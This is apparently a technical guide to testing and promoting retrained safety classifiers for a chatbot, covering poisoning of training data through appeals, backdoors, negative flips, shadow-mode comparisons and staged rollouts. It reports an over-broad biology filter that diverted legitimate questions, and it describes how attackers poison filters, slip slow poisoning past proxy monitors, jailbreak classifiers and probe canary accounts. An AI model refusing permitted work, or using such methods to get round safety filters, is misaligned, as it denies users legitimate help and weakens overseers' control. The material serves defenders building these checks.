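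The gate helped when candidates were weak. With 512 examples per class and no drift, the strict gate beat always promoting by 1.68, 0.51 and 0.34 points on the three data sets, recovering nearly all of the loss. It needed 32 labels per candidate, whereas raising the training set to 2,000 examples per class takes 2,976 additional labels. Once candidates had the larger training set, neither gate had a measurable average benefit, with or without drift, and the strict one reduced performance by 0.34 points on UNSW-NB15.

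Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also ran 13 replays of real traffic in its original order. In every replay, always promoting the retrained model did at least as well overall as never updating. The results for four of the replays show the gates' drawbacks and benefits.

| Replay | Old model, never updated | Always promote | Simple gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +27.6 | +28.8 |
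| CICIDS2017, Thursday to Friday | 49.0% | +36.1 | +27.7 | +26.5 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 20% for training | 82.9% | +8.4 | +9.9 | +11.1 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 40% for training | 84.2% | +7.6 | +8.4 | +9.0 |

When the old model had collapsed to guessing level, the gates delayed its replacement and lost seven to ten points compared with always promoting. When the old model still worked fairly well, the gates did slightly better than always promoting, though these differences are only descriptive. A more cautious gate, which formally limited the chance of wrongly declaring a candidate better, gained only 1.6 points in the Thursday-to-Friday replay, while always promoting gained 36.1.

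The 13 replays don't show that promotion is always safe. In four of the seven that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues report in full, the old model scored below 60%, so almost any update would have helped. ToN-IoT, where they had seen the largest loss, couldn't be replayed because it has no timestamps. They don't claim to estimate how often updates do harm in practice.

The chatbot differs from the experiments in two other ways. First, harmful exchanges are so rare in its traffic that a random sample of 32 would contain none about 97% of the time. In the intrusion experiments, the gate already gave no protection when attacks made up 1% of traffic, so the chatbot team has to collect harmful examples deliberately. Second, the experiments assumed honest training data. They suggest that a gate adds little to average accuracy when a candidate is well made, but they don't test whether it stops a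 poisoned candidate, which is a stronger reason for a safety filter to have a gate. The team should choose checks that it can run in hours, so that a failing model doesn't stay in place for weeks.

### Where the training examples came from

The easiest check comes before training. For each example, the team should record where the text came from, who labelled it, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. In guidance written with the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends cryptographic signatures for data sets and a change log that nobody can rewrite. If the training database fails its certificate check, the organisation should stop the training run and audit the data. The agencies want new user feedback to meet the same standard as the original training data.

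Feedback needs this care because attackers try to manipulate it. According to Bursztein, attackers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He doesn't report whether any succeeded. He advises limiting the share of training data that any small group of users or network addresses can supply, either by capping each user's examples or by reducing their weight as the user reports more.

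Appeals against the chatbot's flags are open to the same abuse. If attackers control 200 accounts and win 40 appeals with each, they add 8,000 examples labelled harmless to the training data. A cap of five appeals per account reduces this to 1,000. Alternatively, the team could give an account's first appeal full weight, its second half, its third a third, and so on. Each account's 40 appeals would then count as about 4.3, and all 8,000 as about 860. Attackers can respond by buying more accounts, which Bursztein says black markets sell routinely. The team should therefore also apply the limit to groups of accounts that share an address, a creation date or near-identical messages.

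A limit on each source's share of the training messages might miss an attack that uses a small number of very long messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. They sent it emails containing an entire English dictionary. The filter's owner would correctly label these emails as spam, but the filter then associated ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 such emails made the filter useless. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the rest, so a limit on each source's share of the words would have stopped the attack.

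Attackers can also time their contributions. Wikipedia publishes copies of its data twice a month on a known schedule, and the agencies cite research suggesting that malicious last-minute edits could poison up to 6.5% of it. If the chatbot team retrains on the first of each month with appeals up to the night before, attackers can aim for a similar deadline. Holding every appeal for two weeks before adding it to the training data gives reviewers time to notice a coordinated burst.

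### Replaying later traffic

After training, the team can run the candidate and the main model on stored exchanges and compare their answers. These exchanges should be more recent than the newest example in either model's training data. If the candidate trains on data up to 31 August, the test should use exchanges from September. Otherwise, the candidate may score higher because it saw the test messages in training.

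Dates alone don't guarantee this separation when messages repeat. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that between 11% and 36% of the records in their three data sets duplicated earlier ones, and that identical records had ended up in both training and test data. When they repeated the experiments with each group of identical records confined to one role, the gain from extra training data fell from 1.00 to 0.38 points on ToN-IoT and from 0.82 to 0.53 on CICIDS2017. They also used new random seeds, so they don't attribute the whole change to duplicates. Attack campaigns on the chatbot consist largely of variations on one message, so the team should put each campaign entirely in either the training data or the test data.

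Before the test, the team should also adjust the candidate's threshold on separate labelled data until both models produce about the same number of false positives, then keep it fixed throughout. Otherwise, if the candidate flags 3,000 exchanges a day at a threshold of 0.5 and the main model flags 1,900, the candidate's higher recall may only mean that it flags more of everything.

The replay is also incomplete, because the service soon deletes most text. A harmless message that all six models passed can be replayed only if it was in the small random sample the service keeps. If the candidate would newly flag 300 such messages a day out of a million, a sample of 10,000 would contain about three of them. Live traffic gives a complete count, which is one reason to run a paired comparison on it later.

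### A curated test set

Bursztein's third defence against skewing is a "golden" data set, a collection of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must judge accurately before launch. AWS's security guidance for customers, *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, similarly recommends running the new and previous models on the same test sets and looking for losses in particular areas. This comparison can reveal a candidate that has better overall recall but has become much worse at one kind of request.

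The chatbot team could collect 40 examples of each type of harmful request in its policy, along with harmless requests that resemble them, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. A candidate that misses 5% of one type has a 13% chance of getting all 40 right, so a rule that allows no mistakes would reject it 87% of the time. About a third of the time, the same rule would also reject a good candidate that misses only 1%. The team may do better to allow no mistakes only on the most dangerous types, and to investigate any other type on which the candidate makes several more mistakes than the main model.

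The set must stay out of the training data. If engineers add failed items to the next training run, a pass shows only that the candidate has learned those items. The set should also get new examples after each confirmed attack, and the people who prepare the training data should not be able to edit it. Its labels should come from reviewers and never from user feedback, because attackers could otherwise use that feedback to corrupt both the set and the training data.

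### Inputs that the old model got right

Overall scores can also hide negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. As *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out, a new model can have negative flips even if it makes fewer errors in total. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all inputs. A positive flip is an old mistake that the new model corrects.

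Candidate 1, the candidate described at the start, catches the 900 harmful exchanges that the main model catches plus 50 more, and its 900 false positives are all among the main model's 1,000. Suppose Candidate 2 also catches 950 harmful exchanges and has 900 false positives, but on different exchanges. With a label for every exchange in a day, the team would see the following results, grouped by the four outcomes that *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) distinguishes.

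| Outcome | Candidate 1, harmful | Candidate 1, harmless | Candidate 2, harmful | Candidate 2, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 900 | 998,000 | 860 | 997,700 |
| Both models wrong | 50 | 900 | 10 | 600 |
| Positive flip | 50 | 100 | 90 | 400 |
| Negative flip | 0 | 0 | 40 | 300 |

Each candidate makes 950 errors a day, compared with the main model's 1,100. Candidate 1 causes no negative flips. Candidate 2 causes 340, or 0.034% of all traffic. However, the rate is 4% among harmful exchanges, because Candidate 2 misses 40 that the service used to stop.

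With only two classes, an input is a flip exactly when the two models disagree on it. To count the flips among a million exchanges, reviewers therefore need to label only those on which the models disagree. For Candidate 2 there are 830, of which 490 are positive flips and 340 are negative, so the update removes a net 150 errors.

Any retraining causes some negative flips. If proxy A, the copy of the main model trained with another random seed, disagrees with the main model on 1,100 exchanges a day and makes the same number of errors, 550 of the disagreements must be negative flips. Candidate 2's 340 would be unremarkable by comparison. The team should look at which exchanges flipped. The 40 new misses may be due to chance if they cover many topics, but if 35 of them are requests for help with one type of fraud, probably either the candidate has become worse at detecting that fraud or somebody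 has tampered with its training data.

Flips can also affect inputs far from the threshold. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases a new model can reverse the old model's high-confidence decisions, for example because it has learned a misleading correlation. Negative flips are most likely when an update adds new classes, as it would if the chatbot team divided "harmful" into several categories. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* describes a security version, in which the new model still classifies the original input correctly but misclassifies a slightly altered version that the old model classified correctly. To find these flips, the team has to replay its past attacks with small changes in wording.

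### Poisoning that passes the tests

Nelson and colleagues propose a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each training message, it trains a small filter on 20 emails, adds the message, and measures the damage on 50 test emails. It keeps messages that do a lot of damage out of the real training set. They report that the defence substantially reduced the effect of the dictionary attack, in which every poisoned email is harmful on its own.

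The chatbot team can't retrain a language model once for each example, but it could apply the idea to whole data sources. For example, it could fit a new last layer with and without the month's appeals and compare the two on the curated set. A lower score with the appeals included would show that they do harm as a group.

The method works only if the test examples include the kind of input that the poison affects. Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, designed to block one particular legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid. When the attackers guessed 30% of the email's words and sent 300 poisoned messages, the filter's decision changed for 60% of the targets. Such an attack might do little damage to performance on a general test set. *Development-time threats*, from the software security organisation OWASP, describes the same difficulty with backdoors. A model with a backdoor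 behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that only the attacker knows, and ordinary test sets don't contain that trigger.

OWASP also suggests training several models on random parts of the data and treating a model that deviates from the rest as a sign of tampering. This works less well as the amount of poison grows. With ten parts and five poisoned examples, about six parts would contain none, but with 50 poisoned examples nearly every part would contain some, and the models would all learn the same poisoned behavior. Splitting the data by source or by date avoids spreading the poison evenly.

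Proxy B was trained on older data, so it already provides a split by date. Before promotion, the team can run B and the candidate on the same later exchanges and have reviewers read those that B flags and the candidate passes. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* recommends this kind of comparison with an older or trusted model, and warns that the trusted model and its pipeline must stay secure and unchanged.

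A patient attacker can still get through. Suppose the main model scores a certain harmful wording at 0.80, and poisoned appeals lower the score by 0.04 at each monthly retraining, so every candidate differs little from its predecessor. At the eighth retraining, the score reaches 0.48 and the main model starts to pass the wording. If the team also retrains B every month, always with data six months old, B keeps flagging the wording for another six months. An attacker who sends hardly any such requests during that time will cause too few disagreements to raise an alarm. From the fourteenth retraining, B passes the wording too. If proxies A, D and E learn from the same appeals, their scores will probably have fallen as well, and all of these models will then classify the campaign as harmless.

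The agencies' advice for distinguishing drift from attack doesn't help here. They suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, so a change of 0.04 a month would look like drift.

A proxy that the team leaves unchanged while B moves forward would still show the total shift. The team can also train one proxy only on its own reviewers' labels, with no appeals or user reports, though this won't help if the reviewers have gradually come to accept the wording.

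## Comparing the candidate with the main model on mirrored traffic

Suppose a new candidate has passed the curated test set and the replay, and the team runs it in shadow mode on all one million daily exchanges. Unlike the replay, this gives a complete count of the exchanges on which the candidate and the main model differ.

### Why only the disagreements need labels

Both models judge the same exchanges, so this is a paired design. As with negative flips, only the exchanges on which the models disagree can show which one is better. There are 1,200 of these on the example day.

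| Decision | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 860 | 340 | 1,200 |
| Only the main model flags | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Only the candidate flags | 70 | 430 | 500 |
| Neither flags | 30 | 997,570 | 997,600 |

The totals in the last column come from the log. Reviewers can fill in the second and third rows by labeling the 1,200 disagreements, and those rows are enough to compare the models. The candidate misses 40 harmful exchanges that the main model catches but catches 70 that the main model misses, so it catches 930 instead of 900. It removes 660 false positives and adds 430, so it wrongly flags 770 harmless exchanges instead of 1,000.

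The comparison would be much less precise without pairing. If each model judged a random half of the day's traffic, the main model would catch about 450 harmful exchanges and the candidate about 465. The number of harmful exchanges in each half varies by chance, so the difference of 15 would have a standard error of about 30.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, measures whether a split such as 70 to 40 could easily be luck. If the two models were equally good at catching harm, each harmful exchange on which they disagree would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 110 tosses, the average number of heads is 55 and the standard deviation is √110/2, or 5.2. A count of 40 is 2.9 standard deviations below the average. The test uses the square of that distance, which simplifies to

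statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. For harmful exchanges, this is (40 − 70)²/110, or about 8.2. For harmless ones, it is (660 − 430)²/1,090, or about 48.5. If there were no real difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 8.2 about 0.4% of the time. A value of 48.5 would practically never occur. On this day's evidence, the candidate is better in both respects.

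The team should test harmful and harmless exchanges separately. If the 40 and the 70 were swapped, the candidate would catch 30 fewer harmful exchanges than the main model. A single test on all 1,200 disagreements would still strongly favour the candidate, with a statistic of about 33, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones ten to one.

The test also assumes that the disagreements are independent, but attack campaigns break that assumption. If 41 of the candidate's 70 extra catches are rewordings of one message, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 41. Counting them once leaves the candidate with 30 extra catches against the main model's 40, so it no longer has an advantage. The team should group near-identical messages before counting. It should also set the length of the run in advance, because testing every day and stopping at the first good result increases false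 alarms, as it does for the disagreement alarm.

Labelling all 1,200 disagreements at a minute each takes reviewers 20 hours. Labelling a random quarter of them takes five hours but reduces the test statistics to about a quarter of their values. The false positive comparison would still be clear at about 12, but the comparison of harmful exchanges would be inconclusive at about 2.

### The harm that both models miss

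The team still doesn't know either model's recall. The labels show that the main model caught 900 harmful exchanges and the candidate caught 930, but recall also depends on how many neither model flagged. If that number is 30, the recalls are 90% and 93%. If it is 530, they are 60% and 62%, and the rest of the table is the same in both cases.

Estimating the shared misses from the overlap between the two models' catches would give too low a number, because the method assumes that the models err independently, and a retrained copy of the main model won't. Ecologists use the same method to estimate a fish population, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the example, the candidate caught 860 of the 900 harmful exchanges that the main model caught, or 95.6%. If it caught the same share of all harmful exchanges, its 930 catches would imply a total of about 973, leaving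 only three that both models missed, when the true number is 30.

Labeling a random sample of the exchanges that neither model flagged avoids this assumption, but it takes many labels because only about one in 33,000 of these exchanges is harmful. If reviewers label 10,000 and find no harmful ones, which is the most likely result, the team can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 300 shared misses a day, so the main model's recall could be anywhere between 71% and 93%. To lower the limit to 50 a day, reviewers would have to label about 60,000 exchanges and find no harmful ones.

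The team can get more from its labels by sampling the suspicious exchanges more heavily. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged exchanges either scored above 0.1 on one of the two models or triggered a proxy, and 20 of the 30 shared misses are among them. Labelling 5,000 of these would turn up about five harmful exchanges. Since the reviewers read one in four, each counts as four, which gives an estimate of 20 with a standard error of about 8. The estimate for the other 977,600 exchanges is much less precise. If reviewers label 5,000 of them and find one harmful exchange, it counts as nearly 200, far more than the 20 estimated from the suspicious group. The team also has to draw both samples within a day or two, before the service deletes the text.

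### When only the main model's flags get reviewed

Reviewers already read the exchanges that the main model flags, but comparing the models on those exchanges alone favors the main model, because it caught every harmful exchange in the sample. In the example, the reviewers would read 1,900 exchanges and find 900 harmful ones, of which the candidate flags 860. The candidate would appear to have a recall of 96% and the main model 100%, and the comparison would miss the 70 harmful exchanges that only the candidate catches.

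The same shortcut makes the candidate's false positive count look too low. The count appears to fall from 1,000 to 340, because nobody has read the 430 harmless exchanges that only the candidate flags. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which one model's decisions determine which cases get labeled. The problem compounds if the team trains its next model on the same labels, because that model will never learn from the harm that the current one misses. Reviewing everything that either model flags removes the bias from the comparison, but the team still won't know how much harm both models miss.

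*Regime-Conditional Verification*, a 2026 paper on adapting safety classifiers, notes that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so in practice safety means whatever the deployed classifier flags. By that definition, all 1,200 disagreements would count as the candidate's errors, and no candidate could ever outperform the deployed classifier. Reviewers should therefore judge each exchange against the operator's written policy, without knowing which model flagged it.

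### Mistakes in the labels

Labelling errors can make the candidate's advantage statistically insignificant. Suppose reviewers get 5% of the labels wrong at random. They mislabel as harmful about 33 of the 660 harmless exchanges that only the main model flags, and about 22 of the 430 that only the candidate flags. They also miss a few of the harmful ones. The apparent catches become 71 for the main model and 88 for the candidate, and McNemar's statistic falls from 8.2 to 1.8. The errors favour the main model because it flags more harmless exchanges, which reviewers can mislabel as harmful.

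A second reviewer can correct most of this by reading only the 159 exchanges the first labelled harmful. If the second reviewer also errs 5% of the time, independently of the first, about 38 and 64 exchanges remain and the statistic recovers to about 6.9. The second review would not help if both reviewers misread the policy in the same way.

Automated labelling has its own errors. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot guarded by an earlier version of its safety classifiers, and used Claude to grade the results. According to Anthropic's account, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question, and 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. An error rate of 0.26% would hardly matter among the disagreements, but in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges it could produce 26 false discoveries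 of harm, compared with an expected 0.3 real ones.

### Showing that a candidate is no worse

Often the team doesn't need a candidate that is better in every respect. It might want fewer false positives at the same recall. A test that finds no significant difference in recall is not enough to show that recall is the same, because a small sample will usually miss a real difference.

The usual solution is for the team to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept, before seeing the results. The chatbot team might accept 20 fewer catches a day, about 2% of the main model's 900. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference and approves the candidate on this point only if the whole interval lies above −20. The standard error of the difference is approximately √(b + c). In the main example, the difference is 30 with a 95% interval from 9 to 51, so the candidate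 passes.

Suppose a different candidate loses 50 catches and gains 45. McNemar's statistic is only 0.3, but the interval for the difference runs from −24 to +14, so the candidate could still be losing more catches than the team will accept. If the counts are the same on a second day, the interval for the daily difference narrows to between −18.5 and +8.5, and the candidate passes.

The size of the margin is a judgement about harm and can't be derived statistically. Missing 20 more messages may be tolerable if they are mildly abusive but unacceptable if they ask for help with weapons, so the team may need a separate margin for each type of request.

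### Results by language and user group

A candidate that is better overall can be worse for some users. Suppose 6% of the chatbot's traffic is in Vietnamese. This traffic includes 60 harmful exchanges a day, and the main model catches 54 of them. The candidate misses 15 of those 54 but catches three that the main model misses, for a total of 42. It also raises false positives in Vietnamese from 60 to 210 a day. Overall, the candidate still has 30 more catches and 230 fewer false positives, because its gains in other languages are larger.

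The counts within a group are small, so the team should replace McNemar's formula with the exact coin-toss probability. A split of 15 to 3 or worse in either direction has a probability of about 0.75%. Across 20 languages, the chance of at least one such split by luck is up to 14%. It makes more sense to investigate every large split and check it against further days of data than to apply the Bonferroni correction. A false alarm only adds a few days of shadow running, while a missed problem leaves a whole group with a worse filter.

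Topic and input length matter as well as language. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like ordinary security work. They measured false positives separately on unrelated requests, harmless requests that resemble attacks, conversations with several turns, and long inputs from ordinary traffic. Probes trained only on short inputs did not generalize well to long ones. An average over all traffic could hide this failure if long inputs are a small share of requests.

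### Constitutional Classifiers++ in shadow mode

Anthropic has published results from a shadow run on a large chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues describe the system, which has two stages. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every exchange while the chatbot writes its reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the two logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

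The system ran in shadow mode on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues call this substantially lower than the 0.38% that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported for the earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, but the two figures measure different things.

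| | Earlier system | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| What it measures | Increase in refusals compared with the same chatbot without classifiers | Share of queries that the system flags |
| Traffic | 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai | One month of production traffic |
| Chatbot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported in its announcement of the earlier system that the increase was not statistically significant. The figure also depends on the written rules that define harm. Sharma and colleagues got 0.38% with rules about chemical weapons, but the same method with rules for a system covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

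Cunningham and colleagues also give refusal rates for their own implementations of four systems, which allows a closer comparison. The rate was 0.073% for the last-generation system, 0.038% for a single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, 0.036% for a two-stage version without probes, and 0.050% for the final system. On these figures, the final system refused queries about a third less often than the last-generation one, but more often than either intermediate version. According to a caption, the rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, which doesn't match the month-long shadow run. The systems also guarded different chatbots, so this is not a paired comparison either.

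Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused, which includes any harmful ones. Shadow mode can measure a flag rate without labels, but that rate gives only an upper limit on false positives. A system that flags 0.05% of queries can't be wrongly flagging more than 0.05% of them, which is useful to know for a team worried about annoying its users.

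A flag rate alone doesn't show how many attacks a filter misses, since a filter that flagged nothing would have a rate of zero. In the chatbot case, where 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, a filter that flagged 0.05% of exchanges could catch at most half of the harmful ones. Anthropic's classifiers look for a much narrower kind of harm, which is presumably much rarer, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

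Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to attack the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers of the last-generation system had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Testers of the two-stage version without probes found five in 569,000 attempts, equivalent to 1.7 in 198,000. The tests therefore suggest an improvement over the last generation but don't show whether the final system is better than the two-stage version without probes. The questions and rewards also changed between campaigns.

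### Other accounts from developers

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the filter it had released with Claude Fable 5 in June, which deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, reducing these diversions by about 85% in its own testing. The paper reports that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how often. The new filter allows most of what the old one blocked, so the important number is how many of those newly allowed requests are harmful. In a paired comparison, reviewers would estimate this by labelling a sample of them.

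Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini informed filters now in use there. Kramár and colleagues measured the probes' false positives partly on real user traffic with personal details removed, and misses on collections of attacks. They concluded that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, a 2026 report on a checker for AI agents, describes a rule meant to detect fabricated text by its repeated phrases. On its first run in shadow mode, the rule misfired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. The developers fixed it the same day, before it could raise the same false alarm daily in live use. The checker then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This is good evidence that the fix worked on ordinary content, but it doesn't show whether the checker would catch a real fabrication.

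Leong ran a second language model beside a first on 200 queries, 150 of them harmless, and got no false positives. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to 2.5%, which would mean about 25,000 false positives a day on the chatbot's traffic. Leong presents the run as a test of cost, delay and false alarms, not attack detection.

### What changes when the decisions are real

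In shadow mode, the candidate's decisions don't affect users, so its 430 new false positives don't lead anyone to complain, appeal or leave. The log also can't show how users react to the way a filter intervenes. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a diversion. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that within hours, users were complaining of numerous false positives, including an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology. The strongest objections were to a safeguard that quietly gave worse answers to requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic responded by making the intervention visible. These user reports don't measure an error rate, but a shadow log could not have revealed the objection to secrecy, because it didn't concern which requests the filter flagged.

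The main model also shapes the mirrored traffic. If it blocks a request, the user may reword it three times, so the candidate receives four exchanges when it might have passed the first and received only one. If the main model passes a request that the candidate would have blocked, the conversation continues, and the candidate judges replies that would never have existed under its own control. The comparison is fair for each individual exchange, but the candidate's daily totals after promotion may differ from those on mirrored traffic.

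Shadow mode also leaves the blocking mechanism untested. During Anthropic's first test with paid attackers, one report seemed to show a complete break of the filter. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the content correctly, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. A candidate in shadow mode would have logged the same correct flag, and the team would have had no sign of the leak.

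Fernández-Barrios and colleagues define the value of promoting a model as a weighted average of its advantage in balanced accuracy across a chosen number of future batches. They point out that a labelled sample estimates only the present advantage. Ordinary drift can slowly reduce that advantage, and attackers can remove it quickly because they can start learning from the candidate's decisions as soon as those take effect.

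In Anthropic's public demonstration, no participant got past all eight levels during the first five days. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with an attack that worked on every question. Participants could learn from the classifiers' responses, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. An automatic grader also told participants how well they were doing, which made attacking easier than it would normally be. In shadow mode, attackers get no responses from the candidate to learn from.

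For the same reason, a collection of past attacks is too easy a test for the candidate. If the team replays 100 attacks that got past the main model and the candidate flags 60, the main model necessarily scores zero, because the set contains only its own failures. Attackers working against the candidate would have produced a different 100. Paid testers can remove that bias by attacking the candidate directly before promotion, though only live decisions show what real attackers and users will do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, a 2026 proposal for clinical and research platforms, pairs shadow running with limited live rollouts for features that directly influence what users do, with stopping criteria set in advance.

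## Exposing the candidate in stages and deciding on promotion

The team has to let the candidate's decisions take effect to see how users and attackers respond to them. It can limit the harm from mistakes by starting with a small share of the traffic and increasing it in steps. The main model keeps running in shadow mode on every exchange the candidate decides, so reviewers can still label disagreements between the two models.

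### A plan with three stages

The plan below is for the candidate from the paired comparison, which catches 930 of the 1,000 daily harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 770 harmless ones. The team should write it before the first stage, when nobody has a result to defend.

| | Canary | Wider share | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and duration | 1% for three days | 10% for one week | All, with the old main model in shadow for a month |
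| Harmful exchanges a day | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Entry | Candidate passed the curated test set and the paired shadow comparison; the team has rehearsed switching back | No stop in the canary; reviewers have labelled its disagreements | Loss of catches within the agreed margin; no unexplained loss in any language |
| Stop | Any text delivered after a flag; exchanges without a score; five or fewer flags in a day, or 30 or more | Net loss of more than 14 catches; successful appeals at twice the main model's rate | The same limits, scaled up; a disagreement alarm |
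| Sign-off | The engineer who owns the model | A reviewer who didn't build the candidate | The manager accountable for the filter |

The flag limits in the canary are based on the expected daily count. The candidate flagged 1,700 exchanges a day in shadow mode, so a 1% canary should produce about 17. By chance alone, the count would reach 30 on about 0.3% of days and drop to five or fewer on less than 0.1%. A fault that doubled the number of flags would raise the count to 30 or more on about three days in four.

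The week at 10% contains about 700 harmful exchanges. If the shadow results hold, the candidate will miss 28 that the main model catches and catch 49 that it misses. The net gain of 21 has a 95% interval from 4 to 38, well above the limit of −14, which is the earlier margin of 20 catches a day scaled to 700 harmful exchanges. The week also repeats the shadow test on conversations that follow the candidate's decisions. If the candidate does better again, its advantage probably doesn't come from the main model's influence on the earlier traffic.

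The team can check the stop conditions every hour, because a false stop delays the rollout by only a few days. It should check the entry conditions for the next stage only once, at the end of the current stage, because a candidate checked every hour could eventually pass by luck.

### What a 1% canary can measure

Suppose the team wants to use live traffic to tell a recall of 80% from a recall of 90%. The candidate decides 1% of the traffic, and the team compares it with another 1% that the main model decides. With a 5% chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist (which gives the 1.96 below) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the 0.84), the number of harmful exchanges needed in each group is

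n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

At 10 harmful exchanges a day, this takes about 20 days. Using all the other 99% of traffic for comparison would cut the requirement to about 126 harmful exchanges in the canary, or 13 days. Both figures assume that reviewers find every harmful exchange, including those the candidate passed. The 196 harmful exchanges are scattered among about 196,000, which would take one reviewer more than 3,200 hours to read at a minute each.

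Shadow mode needs far fewer, because both models judge the same exchanges. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, give a formula for such paired comparisons:

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in recall and ψ is the share of harmful exchanges that exactly one model catches. If the two models' misses correlate at 0.5, ψ is 0.14 and n is about 108 harmful exchanges, which shadow mode on all traffic collects in under three hours. The candidate's actual advantage is three points, 93% against 90%. Detecting it in shadow mode takes about 960 harmful exchanges, roughly a day's worth. Two separate groups, each with 1% of traffic, would need about 1,350 each, which would take more than four months to collect.

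Keeping the main model in shadow on the canary traffic makes that comparison paired too, but at 10 harmful exchanges a day, collecting 108 would still take 11 days. The team should therefore settle the recall question in shadow mode and use the canary to find faults that appear only when decisions are live. With 17 flags a day, an engineer can check by hand that the service blocked each reply. This would probably expose a blocking error like the one in Anthropic's first test with paid attackers.

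The 10% stage shows more about how users react. If one in ten wrongly flagged users appeals, it produces about eight justified appeals a day, compared with less than one in the 1% canary. Neither stage gives attackers much time. In Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody got past every level until the sixth day, so the team needs to keep watching for attacks after the candidate reaches full service.

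### Assigning requests or accounts

In their simulated canary, Sadeghian and colleagues assign each request separately, sending exactly one in every five to the new model. With a chatbot filter, a single conversation could then switch between models, and the service might block a message and allow the same message a minute later. An attacker who keeps resending a blocked request would also reach both models. If the candidate receives 1% of requests, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of reaching it at least once, so a wording that only the candidate misses will probably get through eventually. However, the failed attempts would leave many flags on the account.

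Assigning whole accounts to one model gives each user consistent decisions and lets the team link an appeal or a user's departure to that model. However, this method is more vulnerable to an attacker with many accounts. Someone with 200 accounts has an 87% chance of having at least one in a 1% canary. The attacker can send the same borderline messages from all of them, notice which accounts get different answers, and send an entire campaign through those. If 400 harmful exchanges a day arrived this way, the canary would contain 410 instead of 10, and the attacker would know the candidate's weak points before it reached full service.

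To make this harder, the service can derive the assignment from the account's identifier and a secret key, so that nobody can predict it. It can also assign linked accounts as a group, as it does when it limits appeals, and use the main model for accounts opened after the canary began. The team should also check which accounts the main model flags, counting both its live and shadow decisions. If the 1% of accounts in the canary produce 5% of those flags, somebody may have worked out which accounts are in it.

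Assigning by account also increases the required sample size, because one person's messages resemble each other. If harmful exchanges come in groups of five per account and the outcomes within a group correlate at 0.5, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The test then needs 588 harmful exchanges instead of 196 and takes 59 days instead of 20. The longer test matters little if the team has already measured recall in shadow mode, so assigning by account is the better choice for a conversational filter. Assigning by request is adequate where each input stands alone and senders never learn the decision.

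### Retrain, alert or roll back

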